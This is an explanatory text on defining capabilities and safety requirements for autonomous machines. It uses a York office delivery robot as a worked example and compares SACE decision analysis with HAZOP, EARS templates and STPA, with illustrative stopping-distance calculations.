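A limit such as the delivery robot's 11 lux applies to a function that its designers have already described in detail. The customer asks only for small packages to be carried between offices, so the designers have to work out what the robot must be able to do. The table shows the output of each step for the York robot, with illustrative numbers in the last two rows.

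| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| User need | Carry small packages between offices |
| Concept definition | Anyone in the building can request a robot, which takes a package to a chosen destination |
| List of capabilities | Travel along corridors, pass through doors, use the lift; no loading or unloading |
| Division into stages | Sense objects; recognise which are in the way; choose a speed and path; steer and brake |
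| Scenario steps | Leave the sender, check the path for objects and blind corners, reach the recipient |
| Decision point | An object is on the path: continue, slow down, go around it or stop |
| Hazardous scenario | The robot is following its path, an object is on it, and the robot keeps its speed and direction |
| System-level safety requirement | Stop at least 0.5 m short of a standing object |
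| Requirement on a part | The forward sensor detects a standing object from 1.3 m away |

### From a need to a list of capabilities

*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) describes robots that deliver packages in a three-floor building with a goods lift and a management system that controls the doors, lift and lighting. A central server assigns deliveries, but each robot controls its own movement. The paper divides package delivery into four use cases: requesting a robot, loading, travelling to the destination and unloading. Travelling has six special cases: a moving object in the way, a stationary object, a forbidden zone on the route, the lift, a doorway and a blind corner.

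A customer who wants deliveries is unlikely to ask for a robot that can call a lift, but a robot that can't climb stairs needs that capability. Unloading now has its own entry, so the designers are less likely to forget to assign it to someone. The use cases also have preconditions, such as enough battery charge for the trip. Someone or something has to check the charge, and if the robot does it, that is another capability to define.

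### Sensing, understanding, deciding and acting

The designers then divide each capability into the four stages of the machine's cycle: sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The table lists the York robot's generic functions by stage, as Osborne and Hawkins did, and shows how each applies to a box in a corridor.

| Stage | General functions | The box in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Identify objects and conditions such as light | The camera and laser sensor record the box |
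| Understand | Classify objects; work out the robot's position | The software works out that something is standing on the planned path |
| Decide | Plan the mission and the movement | The software selects "stop" |
| Act | Change speed and direction | The brakes slow the wheels |

When a person operates a machine, that person interprets the situation and decides what to do. Osborne and colleagues explain that in conventional software, programmers write the decisions into the code as fixed rules. An autonomous machine selects an action based on its current model of its surroundings, so its designers have to analyse decisions that nobody specified individually.

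Hawkins and colleagues suggest writing each point of understanding as a yes-or-no question, such as whether an obstacle is on the path, to keep understanding separate from deciding. A decision is a choice between actions the machine can control. The robot controls only its speed and direction, so it has few options at each decision point.

The division also helps designers find the right fix. A robot might hit the box because its lens was dirty, its software mistook the box for a shadow, it selected the wrong option, or its brakes were worn. A better camera would help with only some of these faults.

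### Scenario steps

Designers find the decisions by writing out each scenario as a series of steps with a clear start and end. Travelling to the destination might start when the sender closes the robot's lid and end when the robot has confirmed the recipient's identity. In between, the software checks for forbidden zones, objects and blind corners, and each check can lead to a decision. The designers also mark the steps that involve something in the operating domain, such as a person or a door.

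Written lists of conditions soon become unwieldy. Osborne and Hawkins listed 12 conditions, joined by "and/or", that could apply to a single scenario in which the robot follows its planned path. If every combination were possible, the scenario would have 4,096 versions. They found it easier to use activity diagrams, a kind of flowchart in which diamonds mark the questions and decisions.

Designers should also record their assumptions about each scenario, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios*. For the delivery robot, one assumption is that the building management system opens a door on request. If the door doesn't open, the robot has to decide what to do instead, so recording the assumption helps designers identify another decision the robot must make.

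### Analysing a decision

At each decision point, analysts list the machine's options and combine each one with what is really there and what the machine's software registers as being there. Hawkins and colleagues call the latter the "belief state", which can be just a value in the robot's memory. This is a condensed version of their analysis of an object in the robot's path. Dashes mark combinations that their published extract omits.

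| Option | Object present and registered | Object present but not registered | No object present or registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at the same speed | Collision | Collision | Safe |
| Continue more slowly | Less severe collision | Less severe collision | – |
| Change path | Safe | Not possible | – |
| Stop and wait | Possible obstruction | Possible obstruction | – |

A robot can register an object and still collide with it by selecting the wrong option. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a robot standing in a corridor can block someone's way.

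The extract leaves out the case where the software detects an object that isn't there. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who doesn't exist, and the vehicle behind may run into it. If the robot stopped for the same reason, someone walking close behind could trip over it.

Analysts can then rate the severity of each outcome. Severity depends on the surroundings as well as the decision. For example, a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones.

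Osborne and colleagues used the same kind of analysis for blind corners, but they labelled stopping and waiting as "safe but inefficient" when the robot really was approaching one. They exclude safe outcomes from further analysis, so an analyst who accepts this label may never ask whether the robot has stopped in front of a fire exit.

### Why a false belief is a cause

SACE describes a hazardous scenario by what the machine is doing, the relevant state of its surroundings, and the decision it makes. For example, the robot is following its planned path, a standing object is on that path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The belief state helped the analysts find this scenario but isn't part of it. Hawkins and colleagues explain that belief states are only hypothesised causes of a failure.

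If the designers included the belief, they might write "the robot does not detect the box and drives into it". They would then need separate scenarios for a robot that detects the box but drives on anyway and for one that detects the box but is wrong about its own position, even though all three end in the same collision. They might also fit a better camera, consider the first scenario closed, and overlook the other two.

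Leaving out the belief lets one requirement cover all these causes and any nobody has thought of yet. It also makes the requirement easier to test, because someone in the corridor with a tape measure can check whether the robot stopped in time without knowing what its software had registered.

The designers still have to investigate the causes afterwards. Osborne and colleagues do this with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply a set of prompt words to each element of a design and ask what could deviate from the intention. For software that detects objects, Hawkins and colleagues suggest interpreting the prompts like this:

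- "less" means that the software detects fewer objects than are present
- "part of" means that it detects only part of an object
- "other than" means that it classifies an object wrongly

They also add prompts for intermittent detection and for information that is wrong but believable. Molloy (2022) adapts HAZOP to perception systems and considers the "world model" they produce crucial to safety because the machine bases its decisions on it.

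Osborne and colleagues applied HAZOP only to the points that could contribute to a hazardous decision. They obtained 32 safety requirements, three for the building management system and the rest for the robots. They then ran HAZOP on every point in the diagrams, which took 834 lines and produced no further requirements for the robots.

This is good evidence that the shorter method saved work on this project, but the project covered only one robot system in a building that its designers could largely control. Both analyses also used the same diagrams, so a decision missing from the diagrams could easily be missing from both.

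### How "detect obstacles" becomes two definitions

One York requirement is that the robot must slow to 0.25 m/s when it approaches a blind corner. Osborne and colleagues note that the distance at which the robot must detect an object depends on the robot's size, speed and braking, but they don't calculate it. The figures in the following calculation are illustrative.

A robot travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react, brakes at a rate *a*, and must stop with a margin *m* in front of an object. It must detect a standing object from a distance of at least

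*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* + *m*

At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking of 1 m/s² and a margin of 0.5 m, the total distance is 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.3 m.

If a person is walking towards the robot at speed *u*, the distance must also include how far that person walks before the robot has stopped:

*d* = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a* + *m* + *u*(*t* + *v* ÷ *a*)

The robot takes 1.3 seconds to react and stop. A person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.95 m in that time, so the robot must detect them from 3.25 m away, compared with 1.3 m for a standing object. A robot that detected everything from exactly 1.3 m could meet the requirement for standing objects and still be moving at about 0.8 m/s when it hit a walking person.

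The equation also shows why the robot should slow down at a blind corner, where a person may come into view late. At 0.25 m/s, it only needs to detect the person from about 1.4 m away.

"Detect obstacles" is therefore too vague for a capability definition. The designers need one definition for standing objects and another for approaching people.

| Entry | Standing objects | Approaching people |
|---|---|---|
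| Task | Detect an object on the path from at least 1.3 m away and stop 0.5 m short of it | Detect a person walking towards the robot from at least 3.25 m away and stop while they are still 0.5 m away |
| Limits | Robot speed up to 1 m/s; dry floor | The same, with a walking speed up to 1.5 m/s |
| Who does what | The robot detects the object and stops; building staff clear the way if necessary | The robot detects the person and stops; the person walks around it |
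| Who is responsible when | The robot's developer answers for detection and stopping; building staff answer for clearing the corridor once they know about the object | Still to settle: whether the robot must do more if the person keeps walking |

The two tasks also place different demands on the software. One measurement may show that a box is in the way, but the robot needs several to work out that a person is approaching and how fast. Osborne and Hawkins reached a similar division after analysing the York robot. They added requirements to detect moving objects within a set distance and particular standing objects that might be difficult for the available sensors.

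The last entry in the table needs an answer because a stationary robot can still be dangerous. A person walking at 1.5 m/s crosses the remaining half metre in a third of a second, and someone reading a phone could trip over the robot. The designers might have the robot sound a warning earlier, which would be another function to define.

A wet floor can increase both distances by making braking less effective. If it halved the braking rate to 0.5 m/s², the distance for a standing object would rise from 1.3 to 1.8 m. The distance for an approaching person would rise from 3.25 to 5.25 m, because the robot would take a second longer to stop and the person would keep walking. Weaker braking would therefore require the sensors to detect an approaching person from 2 m farther away.

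The robot could slow down instead. At just under 0.6 m/s, 3.25 m would still be enough on the wet floor. But the robot would have to recognise that the floor was wet, and none of the capabilities listed so far covers that.

### Writing the requirements

Designers have to express these results in sentences that everyone reads the same way. Hawkins and colleagues recommend templates from a 2009 paper by Mavin and colleagues, *Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS)*. Mavin and colleagues describe ordinary prose as inherently imprecise and warn that errors in early requirements spread to lower levels. Diagrams and formal notations are more precise, but translating the requirements into them can introduce further problems.

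The templates are simple enough to use without special training. The right-hand column gives an illustrative requirement for each.

| When it applies | Template | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Always | The *system* shall *response* | The robot shall travel at no more than 1 m/s. |
| After an event | When *trigger*, the *system* shall *response* | When an object is standing 1.3 m ahead on its path, the robot shall stop at least 0.5 m short of it. |
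| After something unwanted | If *trigger*, then the *system* shall *response* | If a door fails to open, then the robot shall wait clear of the doorway. |
| During a state | While *state*, the *system* shall *response* | While approaching a blind corner, the robot shall travel at no more than 0.25 m/s. |
| Only with an optional feature | Where *feature is included*, the *system* shall *response* | Where the robot has a lid, the robot shall remain still until the lid is shut. |
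| Under several conditions | A combination of these words | While the robot is moving, when a person walking towards it is 3.25 m away, the robot shall stop before they are within 0.5 m. |

Glinz (2021), in *Requirements Engineering I*, uses an aircraft engine to show how "when" introduces a normal event and "if" introduces a failure. When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, the control system switches it on. If a flag shows that the calculated airspeed is faulty, the control system uses an airspeed from a model instead. Reviewers can then search for "if" to see which failures the designers have considered.

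The templates set the grammar of a requirement but don't define its words. One of SACE's examples requires a moving robot to sound a warning when a person is "present". In an occupied office somebody is nearly always present, so the robot might sound the warning all day. Hawkins and colleagues recommend a project dictionary to define such words.

Osborne and colleagues also want system-level requirements to describe behaviour that is visible from outside the machine. The requirement to stop 0.5 m short of an object does this, but a York requirement that the robot "be aware of blind corners" does not, because an observer can't see awareness. They treat it as a requirement on the understanding component, where engineers can make it more specific. For example, the software might use a depth camera to detect that the visible distance is shorter than usual because somebody has left a bag beside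 a desk.

### Requirements on parts

The requirements for the whole machine form tier 0. Designers divide the machine into its main parts, and those parts into smaller ones. At each tier, they turn the requirements from the tier above into requirements on the parts.

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car, which they first divide into sensing, control and actuation. They then divide sensing into items such as cameras and laser sensors, and can stop there because the developer buys these as finished units. Control has more tiers than sensing. It divides into perception, decision and planning, and perception divides again into locating the car, detecting objects and predicting their movement.

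For the delivery robot, the requirement to stop for an approaching person might divide as follows.

| Tier and part | Requirement | Why it supports the requirement above |
|---|---|---|
| 0: whole robot | Stop while the person is still 0.5 m away | It prevents the collision in the hazardous scenario |
| 1: sensing | Provide usable data on a person from 3.25 m away | This is the distance calculated for 1 m/s |
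| 1: control | Order braking within 0.2 seconds of receiving the data | It leaves 0.1 seconds for delays in the sensor and brakes |
| 1: braking | Slow the robot at 1 m/s² or more with the heaviest permitted package | The calculation assumes this rate |
| 2: detection software | Identify the person within 0.1 seconds | It leaves 0.1 seconds for prediction and the decision |

The right-hand column provides traceability, a record that connects each requirement to the one above it and finally to the hazard. Hawkins and colleagues require designers to justify each connection, not just record it. For example, a supplier may have shown that a laser sensor detects a white board from 3.25 m, but a person in dark clothes reflects less light. The robot could therefore fail to stop even though the record connects the sensor to the right requirement.

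Some information is only implicit in the higher-level requirements. "Stop for an approaching person" should cover a wheelchair user, but an engineer who sees only the lower-level requirement to detect people walking may not think of wheelchair users. Designers therefore have to check that the lower-level requirements preserve the intention of the higher-level ones.

New information can also move up the tiers. If tests show that a heavy package makes the robot brake too slowly, the designers need a weight limit at tier 0, because the person who loads the robot has to know about it.

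### When a part can't meet its requirement

Designers often discover hazards only after they choose the parts. In one of SACE's examples, a shuttle uses cameras to keep its distance from the footpath, but the chosen cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight. The shuttle may therefore drive too close to pedestrians. Designers can respond by changing the design, adding safety requirements or restricting how people use the machine.

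For instance, the robot's designers might want to buy a sensor that detects people reliably only up to 3 m away. They could limit the robot to 0.9 m/s, a speed at which it needs a detection range of just under 3 m. Adding a second sensor of the same model wouldn't solve the problem, because it would have the same range. SACE warns that identical components share the same limitations, so designers who want a useful backup need a different kind of sensor.

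Sometimes the best solution is to give the function back to a person. Osborne and Hawkins observe that designers may not know whether the robot needs to detect moisture until they know how well its tyres grip. If the chosen tyres slip on wet floors and no affordable sensor can distinguish a wet floor from a polished one, designers could leave detection to the cleaner, who knows when the floor is wet.

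The designers could ask the cleaner to close the corridor on the central server before mopping and reopen it when the floor is dry. They would then remove "recognise a wet floor" from the robot's capabilities and add the cleaner's duty to the capability definition. They would also need to give the cleaner a quick way to close the corridor and make sure a replacement cleaner knew about it.

This works only when the cleaner knows the floor is wet. If a visitor spills coffee, the robot may drive through it at full speed. The designers could instead limit the robot to just under 0.6 m/s everywhere, if tests showed this was slow enough for any wet floor in the building. Each trip would take about 70% longer, but the robot would no longer depend on the cleaner to report a wet floor.

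### Comparison with functional hazard assessment and STPA

Aviation engineers often start with a functional hazard assessment. They list the functions of an aircraft or system and ask what would happen if each one failed and whether the crew would know about it. They classify each failure by the severity of its effects and set reliability requirements to match. For a failure that could destroy a large airliner, the usual target is less than one occurrence per billion flight hours.

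For the delivery robot, this assessment would show that losing the brakes without warning is more dangerous than losing them with a warning that keeps the robot parked. It would also help designers decide how reliable the brakes must be. But it could miss the mistake of specifying 1.3 m as the detection distance for people, because the robot could still hit someone with every part working as specified.

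Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to find such problems. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) argues that older methods such as fault trees overlook important causes of accidents, including flawed requirements. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

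The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is a practical guide to STPA, which starts from the losses that people want to prevent. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. A controller may be software, a person or an organisation. Each has a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* notes that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong. The process model is similar to SACE's belief state, and in both methods an error in the model or belief state is a possible cause of a hazard.

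STPA analysts look for four kinds of hazardous command. The robot might fail to brake for a person, or brake when nothing is there and trip someone behind it. It might also brake too late, or release the brakes before the person has passed. Analysts can find the first two errors with SACE's decision table, but the table has no prompt for timing or duration. SACE has the advantage of giving analysts a model of the operating domain to work through, while STPA analysts have to identify the relevant surroundings themselves.

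STPA is also better suited than SACE to problems between several controllers. For example, the central server might send two robots to the lift at once. Both could follow their instructions correctly but block each other and trap someone trying to get out. SACE considers how one machine interacts with others, but it doesn't explicitly cover the additional risks of several machines working together.

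Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems that established methods miss. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe a project in which specialists from aviation authorities and NASA applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through the standard process. They then compared their findings with safety problems that had emerged in service, which the organisers had not told them about beforehand. The specialists found real flaws in designs, requirements and human interactions that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked.

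Most participants also believed that STPA would have caught the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. This is weaker evidence because it is an opinion about accidents whose causes were already well known. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so the evaluation was not fully independent.

*A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* (Fleming, Thomas and Leveson, 2015) argues that aviation's standard assessment process has limited effectiveness for modern, complex aircraft. Ladkin's earlier discussion of such a comparison, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014), gives reason for caution. That comparison used STPA to redo a worked example from the aviation standard. Ladkin accepted this as a normal way to compare methods and agreed that engineers needed something better than the traditional ones, but was wary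 of generalising from the result.

The methods can be used together. McDermid and colleagues argue that established safety processes still apply to autonomous machines but need additions. For the robot, designers could use functional hazard assessment to set the reliability of the brakes, decision analysis for encounters in the corridor, and STPA for the server and the lift. The York experiment compared decision analysis only with HAZOP, so it doesn't show whether STPA would have added to the 32 requirements.

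### Open questions in spacecraft

Passing requirements down through the tiers is harder when parts at several tiers make their own decisions. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (Baker, Wojcik and Phillips, 2025) proposes building autonomous functions into every level of a spacecraft, from the whole satellite to its smallest components, instead of relying on one central controller.

The main example is a motor that turns a satellite's solar panels. An ordinary control loop keeps adjusting the panels to produce as much current as possible. In the Earth's shadow no direction produces much current, so the loop would keep turning the panels without benefit. An autonomous function outside the loop can lock the panels in place until the satellite returns to sunlight.

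A higher-level function may need to override the one that protects the solar cells, for example when locking the panels would interrupt the satellite's main task. It could even let some cells burn out during an unusually important mission. Engineers therefore can't pass the requirement to protect the cells unchanged to the panel-control software. They have to add an exception and decide which level may use it.

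Baker and colleagues leave three basic questions open: what top-level autonomy requirements should look like, how engineers can pass them down to systems and subsystems, and how to test the larger capabilities that result when the parts work together. Engineers can use SACE's tiers to pass down safety requirements, but many of a satellite's autonomous functions exist to complete its mission, and engineers wouldn't find those by starting from hazardous scenarios.

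## How precise and complete must a capability definition be?

Designers could refine a capability definition indefinitely, adding detail at each step. The delivery robot's definition for approaching people includes a detection distance and a walking speed, but not what those people are wearing, whether any of them are children, or whether they come through a glass door. Some of these details affect safety, but early in a project it is hard to know which.

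### Too little detail and too much

Hawkins and colleagues give two examples of descriptions that are too coarse. Both describe the operating domain, but a capability's limits refer to that domain, so a gap in the domain description leaves a gap in the limits. The designers of an office robot list "walls" and "doors", but they also need to record the material, because some laser sensors can't detect a translucent door. The designers of a shuttle bus for pedestrian areas list "people", but they should list children and adults separately, because the differences affect safety. For instance, a bench can hide a small child but not a standing adult.

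The opposite mistake is to list everything the machine could meet. Osborne and Hawkins considered this approach and rejected it. An analyst might have to record each person's height, body type, age, clothing and headgear. Three heights, three body types, four age groups, five colours of clothing, and a hat or no hat would give 360 kinds of person. Five light levels and three floor conditions would raise the total to 5,400 situations, without counting other features such as doors.

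The extra detail also affects the design, because developers tend to write a requirement that the robot detect and classify each item on the list. They may then buy sensors and collect training data for distinctions the robot never needs to make. For example, a robot that stops for anything in its path doesn't have to tell a filing cabinet from a fridge.

The right level of detail depends partly on which components the designers choose. If they choose a laser sensor, the colour of someone's trousers can matter, because the laser may miss dark cloth. A glass door is a problem for that laser but much less so for an ultrasonic sensor, which uses sound. Designers therefore can't finish describing the surroundings until they have chosen the sensors, but they need some description to choose them.

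### Adding detail when the design needs it

The spiral that Osborne and Hawkins propose is a way out of this circle. Their first description of the office contains only broad classes. Moving objects are biological or mechanical, and fixed objects are furniture or parts of the building. At this point the robot has to detect objects so that it can keep its distance, and the designers leave open whether it must tell them apart. Each turn of the spiral then has four steps:

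1. The designers make a design decision, such as choosing a sensor.
2. They update the capabilities, the operating domain and the scenarios to match.
3. They analyse the safety of all three together.
4. They revise the safety requirements and any reduced operating domain.

The next design decision starts another turn. Designers add a detail only when a decision or an analysis shows that they need it.

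At York, the first turn began before the team had chosen any sensors. In the second turn, the team chose the sensors and detection software, took the lighting conditions from the detailed building design, and named the cardboard box, the office chair and the transparent container as difficult objects. It then tested the sensors on these objects under light of different brightness, angle and colour temperature.

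No single sensor passed every test. In darkness, the robot needed both its laser sensor and a point cloud, a set of points measured in three dimensions. The table shows how the description changed between the two turns.

| Part of the description | After the first turn | After the second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Generic functions, such as identifying objects | How this robot performs them with the chosen parts |
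| Operating domain | Rooms, corridors, walls, floors and doors | Also the range of lighting and the three difficult objects |
| Safety requirements | Keep a safe distance from objects | Also the equipment that must be working in the dark |
| Conditions for leaving the domain | The variables that matter | Particular combinations of lighting and faults |

To let the robot recognise the combinations in the last row, the team had to choose monitoring equipment, which started a third turn.

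The tests show that the method can produce useful detail, but they provide little evidence about the sensors. Osborne and Hawkins don't report how many trials they ran or how often each sensor missed an object. A sensor that missed the chair once in 500 attempts and one that never detected it would both count as failing. They also built the models by hand for a single application, and want more iterations of the spiral before trusting the method over a system's whole life.

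The spiral also relies on somebody noticing that a detail is missing. An analyst who sees only the word "door" needs to know that some lasers fail to detect glass to think of asking what the door is made of. The York team knew its sensors well, but a less experienced team could repeat the spiral several times without asking. Giving analysts a list of each sensor's known weaknesses to consult at step 3 would reduce this risk.

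### What people intend and what they write down

A definition can have the right amount of detail and still fail to express what people meant. Engineers call the difference between the intention and the written specification a semantic gap. A customer who asks for a robot to deliver packages also expects it to let people out of the lift before it enters. Nobody writes this down, because a human courier would know to do it.

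A person can do a loosely defined task well for years, because people fill in what their instructions leave out. The gap between what the instructions say and what the task requires widens as a machine takes over more of the judgement and as its surroundings become more varied. Hawkins and colleagues warn that such gaps can make it harder to preserve the intention of a safety requirement from one tier to the next.

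*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2024 workshop with 30 participants. One of its case studies is a robot that helps a person assemble a table. "Pass me the leg" is enough instruction for a human helper, but for the robot, the researchers had to specify that the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure must all be right before the handover. If they had written only "hand the leg to the person", the robot could have dropped it on someone's foot and still met the specification.

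In another case study, from a French Army challenge, operators in a vehicle work with robots on the ground. The scenario doesn't state which tasks the robots must perform autonomously. That may suit a competition, since it leaves teams free to experiment. But on a real mission, an operator might expect a robot that has lost contact to come back, while its designers had assumed it would wait.

Exact numbers don't necessarily close the gap. One of SACE's examples requires a car to keep "sufficient distance" from the vehicle in front to react if it brakes suddenly. To turn this into a number, designers have to assume how hard each car can brake. If both cars travel at speed *v*, the following car takes time *t* to react, and the two cars brake at rates *a*(rear) and *a*(front), the smallest safe gap is roughly

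*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*(rear) − *v*² ÷ 2*a*(front)

when the car in front brakes harder. At 30 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 and 8 m/s², the gap is about 34 metres. If the car in front can actually brake at 10 m/s², it should be 45 metres. A requirement of "34 metres" is easier to test than "sufficient distance", but it would be wrong behind that car. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want designers to validate the assumptions behind such figures and document them in the safety case. It also makes sense to keep the original wording next to the number, so that later engineers know what it was for.

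### Components that learn from data

The gap is especially hard to close for a component that uses machine learning. A programmer can write rules for "stop for a person", but developers train a learned component on examples, and it picks up whatever patterns separate the images labelled "person" from the rest. If very few of those images show wheelchair users, the software may miss one, even though the written definition includes them. The developers therefore have to specify the training data as well as the task.

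Farrell and colleagues point out that it can be hard even to state what such a component should do. Their examples range from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to being polite and letting people pass "when culturally appropriate". They want new specification languages for perception, including ways to describe a component that is sometimes wrong but works with a known probability. That probability would hold only for data similar to the training data.

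They also describe a common pattern for specifications, in which a system assumes that certain conditions hold and guarantees a result in return. The delivery robot's definition for approaching people might then look like this, again with illustrative figures:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Dry floor; light above 11 lux; walking speed up to 1.5 m/s; people who resemble those in the training and test data, including wheelchair users and children |
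| Guarantee | In at least 99.9% of encounters, the robot detects the person from 3.25 m away |

The percentage makes the definition testable, but to support 99.9% with about 95% confidence, the developers would need roughly 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. They also have to count encounters instead of images, because software that checks ten images a second may miss someone in one image and detect them in the next, or it may miss the same person in every image.

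The percentage also helps designers judge whether the component is good enough. If the robot meets 200 people a day and misses one in a thousand, it will miss about one person every five days. The designers would probably want a second protection, such as a bumper that stops the motors on contact, but they would not have seen the need for it from a definition that said only "detects people reliably".

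### How developers write their requirements

There is little evidence about how developers specify autonomous functions in practice. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous online survey, though people answered it between April and June 2019. Of the 129 who started it, only the 110 who had worked on autonomous systems or built software from models could continue. Among those who named their industry, 40% worked in space, 16% in aviation, 13% in the military and only 9% in the car industry. Nearly half of those who answered a question about criticality said that a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

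The questions about requirements cover 51 autonomous system components, such as vision-based navigation. Some respondents described several. Developers had specified 31 of the 51 in the same way as the non-autonomous parts. They used ordinary language more than twice as often as formal notation. They had written requirements for 63% of the components in as much detail as for non-autonomous parts, and for about a quarter in more detail.

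Respondents also rated the difficulties they had met, for 50 components.

| Difficulty | Components with moderate or major difficulty |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the system | 67% |
| Uncertainty about the environment | 57% |
| Achieving the desired level of autonomy | 40% |
| Algorithms that don't always give the same result | 23% |
| People's lack of trust in the system | 15% |
| Interaction between people and computers | 9% |

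Most developers in the survey specified autonomous functions in no more detail than other parts. That could be enough detail, since spacecraft engineers may already write very detailed requirements for ordinary parts. The researchers didn't compare the amount of detail with later failures, so the survey doesn't show whether these developers specified autonomous functions too loosely.

The sample can't support estimates for the whole field either, because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts, mailing lists, conferences and emails to people who had written research papers. They also report totals of 38 people and 58 components for the questions on autonomy, but their breakdown adds up to 40 people and 70 components. Only 12% of the components used machine learning, so the answers are a poor guide to developers who rely on it today. Still, these respondents commonly specified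 autonomous components like any other part, and they often had problems with uncertainty about the environment.

The 9% for human interaction probably shouldn't reassure readers. At each of the four stages, from acquiring information to acting, at least half of the components worked with full autonomy, so many of their developers may have had little human interaction to design. Yet when a component went wrong, the most common response was to notify a human operator.

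Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues recommend defining detailed requirements and operating limits early, because people often have large and unclear expectations of what a system will do. Designers can follow this advice within the spiral, which postpones detail, by settling the tasks, roles and broad limits first, since those come from the customer, and leaving the details that depend on the sensors until later. The York team worked in roughly this order, ruling out stairways and toilets on the first turn and adding the lighting values on the second.

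### Rating capabilities

Designers who are unsure whether they have left something out could use a general list of what autonomous systems do. Farrell and colleagues summarise one such framework, called LENS, which rates a system's level in eight capabilities:

- configurability
- adaptability
- dependability
- autonomy
- interaction
- perception
- cognition
- explainability

"Capability" here means a broad ability, not a task such as carrying a parcel. LENS divides several of the eight capabilities further. Perception, for example, includes recognising elements of the surroundings, which ranges from recognising one kind of element to telling many apart.

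The headings work well as prompts. "Interaction" covers other systems as well as people, so it might remind the delivery robot's designers to consider the lift. "Explainability" prompts them to ask what the robot tells a recipient whose parcel is stuck behind a closed door. The ratings are less useful, for the same reason as the SAE levels. A high rating for perception doesn't show whether the robot can detect a glass door in the dark.

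A small group at the workshop made a different set of ratings, scoring the case studies from 0 to 5 on ten criteria, including how open and uncertain the environment is and how quickly a person would have to take over. All the case studies scored 4 or 5 for risk, but their scores for takeover time ranged from 1 to 5. The group wanted to match each system with a suitable verification technique, and it described the scores as subjective. Designers could also use such scores to decide where more detail is needed. For example, a robot in a public square, where someone may have to take over within seconds, needs a fuller definition than one inside a fence.

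### Checking the definition

Validating a definition means checking that it describes the right thing. Verification comes later and checks that the machine meets its requirements. Hawkins and colleagues suggest several ways to validate scenarios. Designers can also apply these to the capability definition, and each can reveal different mistakes.

Review takes the least effort. It works best when the reviewers have different experience and the definition follows a fixed format, which makes omissions easier to spot. For the delivery robot, the reviewers should include a recipient, a cleaner and the technician as well as engineers. Even a good expert review has limits. Clinicians helped develop DAISY, a decision-support system for an emergency department, but Farrell and colleagues note that its developers had not yet evaluated it with real patients.

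Simulation lets designers test rare or dangerous situations before they have built the machine, and it helps reviewers picture what a written scenario means. But its results depend on the model. In a project on removing debris from orbit, researchers wrote 20 requirements for a robotic arm that grasps objects. Some looked satisfactory in simulation, but tests on a physical arm exposed limitations of the hardware. Feeding recorded data from real sensors into a simulation can bring its results closer to those of physical tests. Formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a model has certain properties, covers every state of the model but can't reveal that someone specified the wrong property.

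Field data can reveal situations that nobody listed. If robots in other buildings keep meeting guide dogs, the definition should cover guide dogs. But designers can only get this data if a similar machine is already operating, and its records will omit anything its sensors missed.

Tests at the limits check whether the designers set them correctly. For the delivery robot, they might test with light at 10, 11 and 12 lux and with people walking slightly slower and faster than 1.5 m/s. They should also test the limits in combination, because a robot that copes with dim light and fast walkers separately may not cope with both at once.

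The methods work better in combination. Researchers on the table-assembly project used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and corrected the models or requirements of each method using results from the others.

### Do SACE's later stages fill the gap?

SACE requires none of these checks for the capability definition, and its safety argument has the same gap. The argument's main claim at the first stage is that the operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. That context consists of the capability definition, the domain and the scenarios, but the supporting argument covers only the last two.

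Designers can make mistakes in a list of capabilities as well as in a model of the operating domain, even though they decide what to build and can only describe what is in, say, an office. The list may include something the machine can't do, or leave out something it does.

Suppose the delivery robot drives itself to a charging point every evening, when the lights are off and the cleaner is mopping the floor. It carries no package, so the trip isn't part of any delivery use case, and the designers leave it off the list. The table is about whether SACE's later checks would find the omission.

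| Later check | Would it find the charging trip? |
|---|---|
| Validation of the operating scenarios | Perhaps, if the reviewers include the cleaner or have records from similar robots |
| Validation of the hazardous scenarios | Unlikely on paper, because the trip has no scenario; perhaps in a simulation of a whole day |
| Validation of the safety requirements for the whole machine | Perhaps, because operators give an independent view, but they mainly check that the requirements cover hazards already identified |
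| Validation of requirements on the parts | No, because it compares each tier with the one above |
| Analysis of hazardous failures in the design | Quite possibly, because analysts look for anything else the design could do |
| Verification | Only by chance, because SACE asks for tests that cover the requirements, domain, scenarios and unusual cases, but doesn't list the capabilities |

The later stages therefore catch some omissions. But most of these stages compare new documents with earlier ones, so something left out at the start can pass through all of them without causing a contradiction. The design analysis is most likely to find the omission because it starts from the machine instead of the list. By then, however, the designers may have bought the sensors, and they would have to go back and write scenarios for a dark corridor with a wet floor.

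When designers reduce a capability, for example after a fault, SACE explicitly requires evidence that the reduction is enough to deal with the hazard. It has no equivalent check for the full capability, which the machine will use most of the time.

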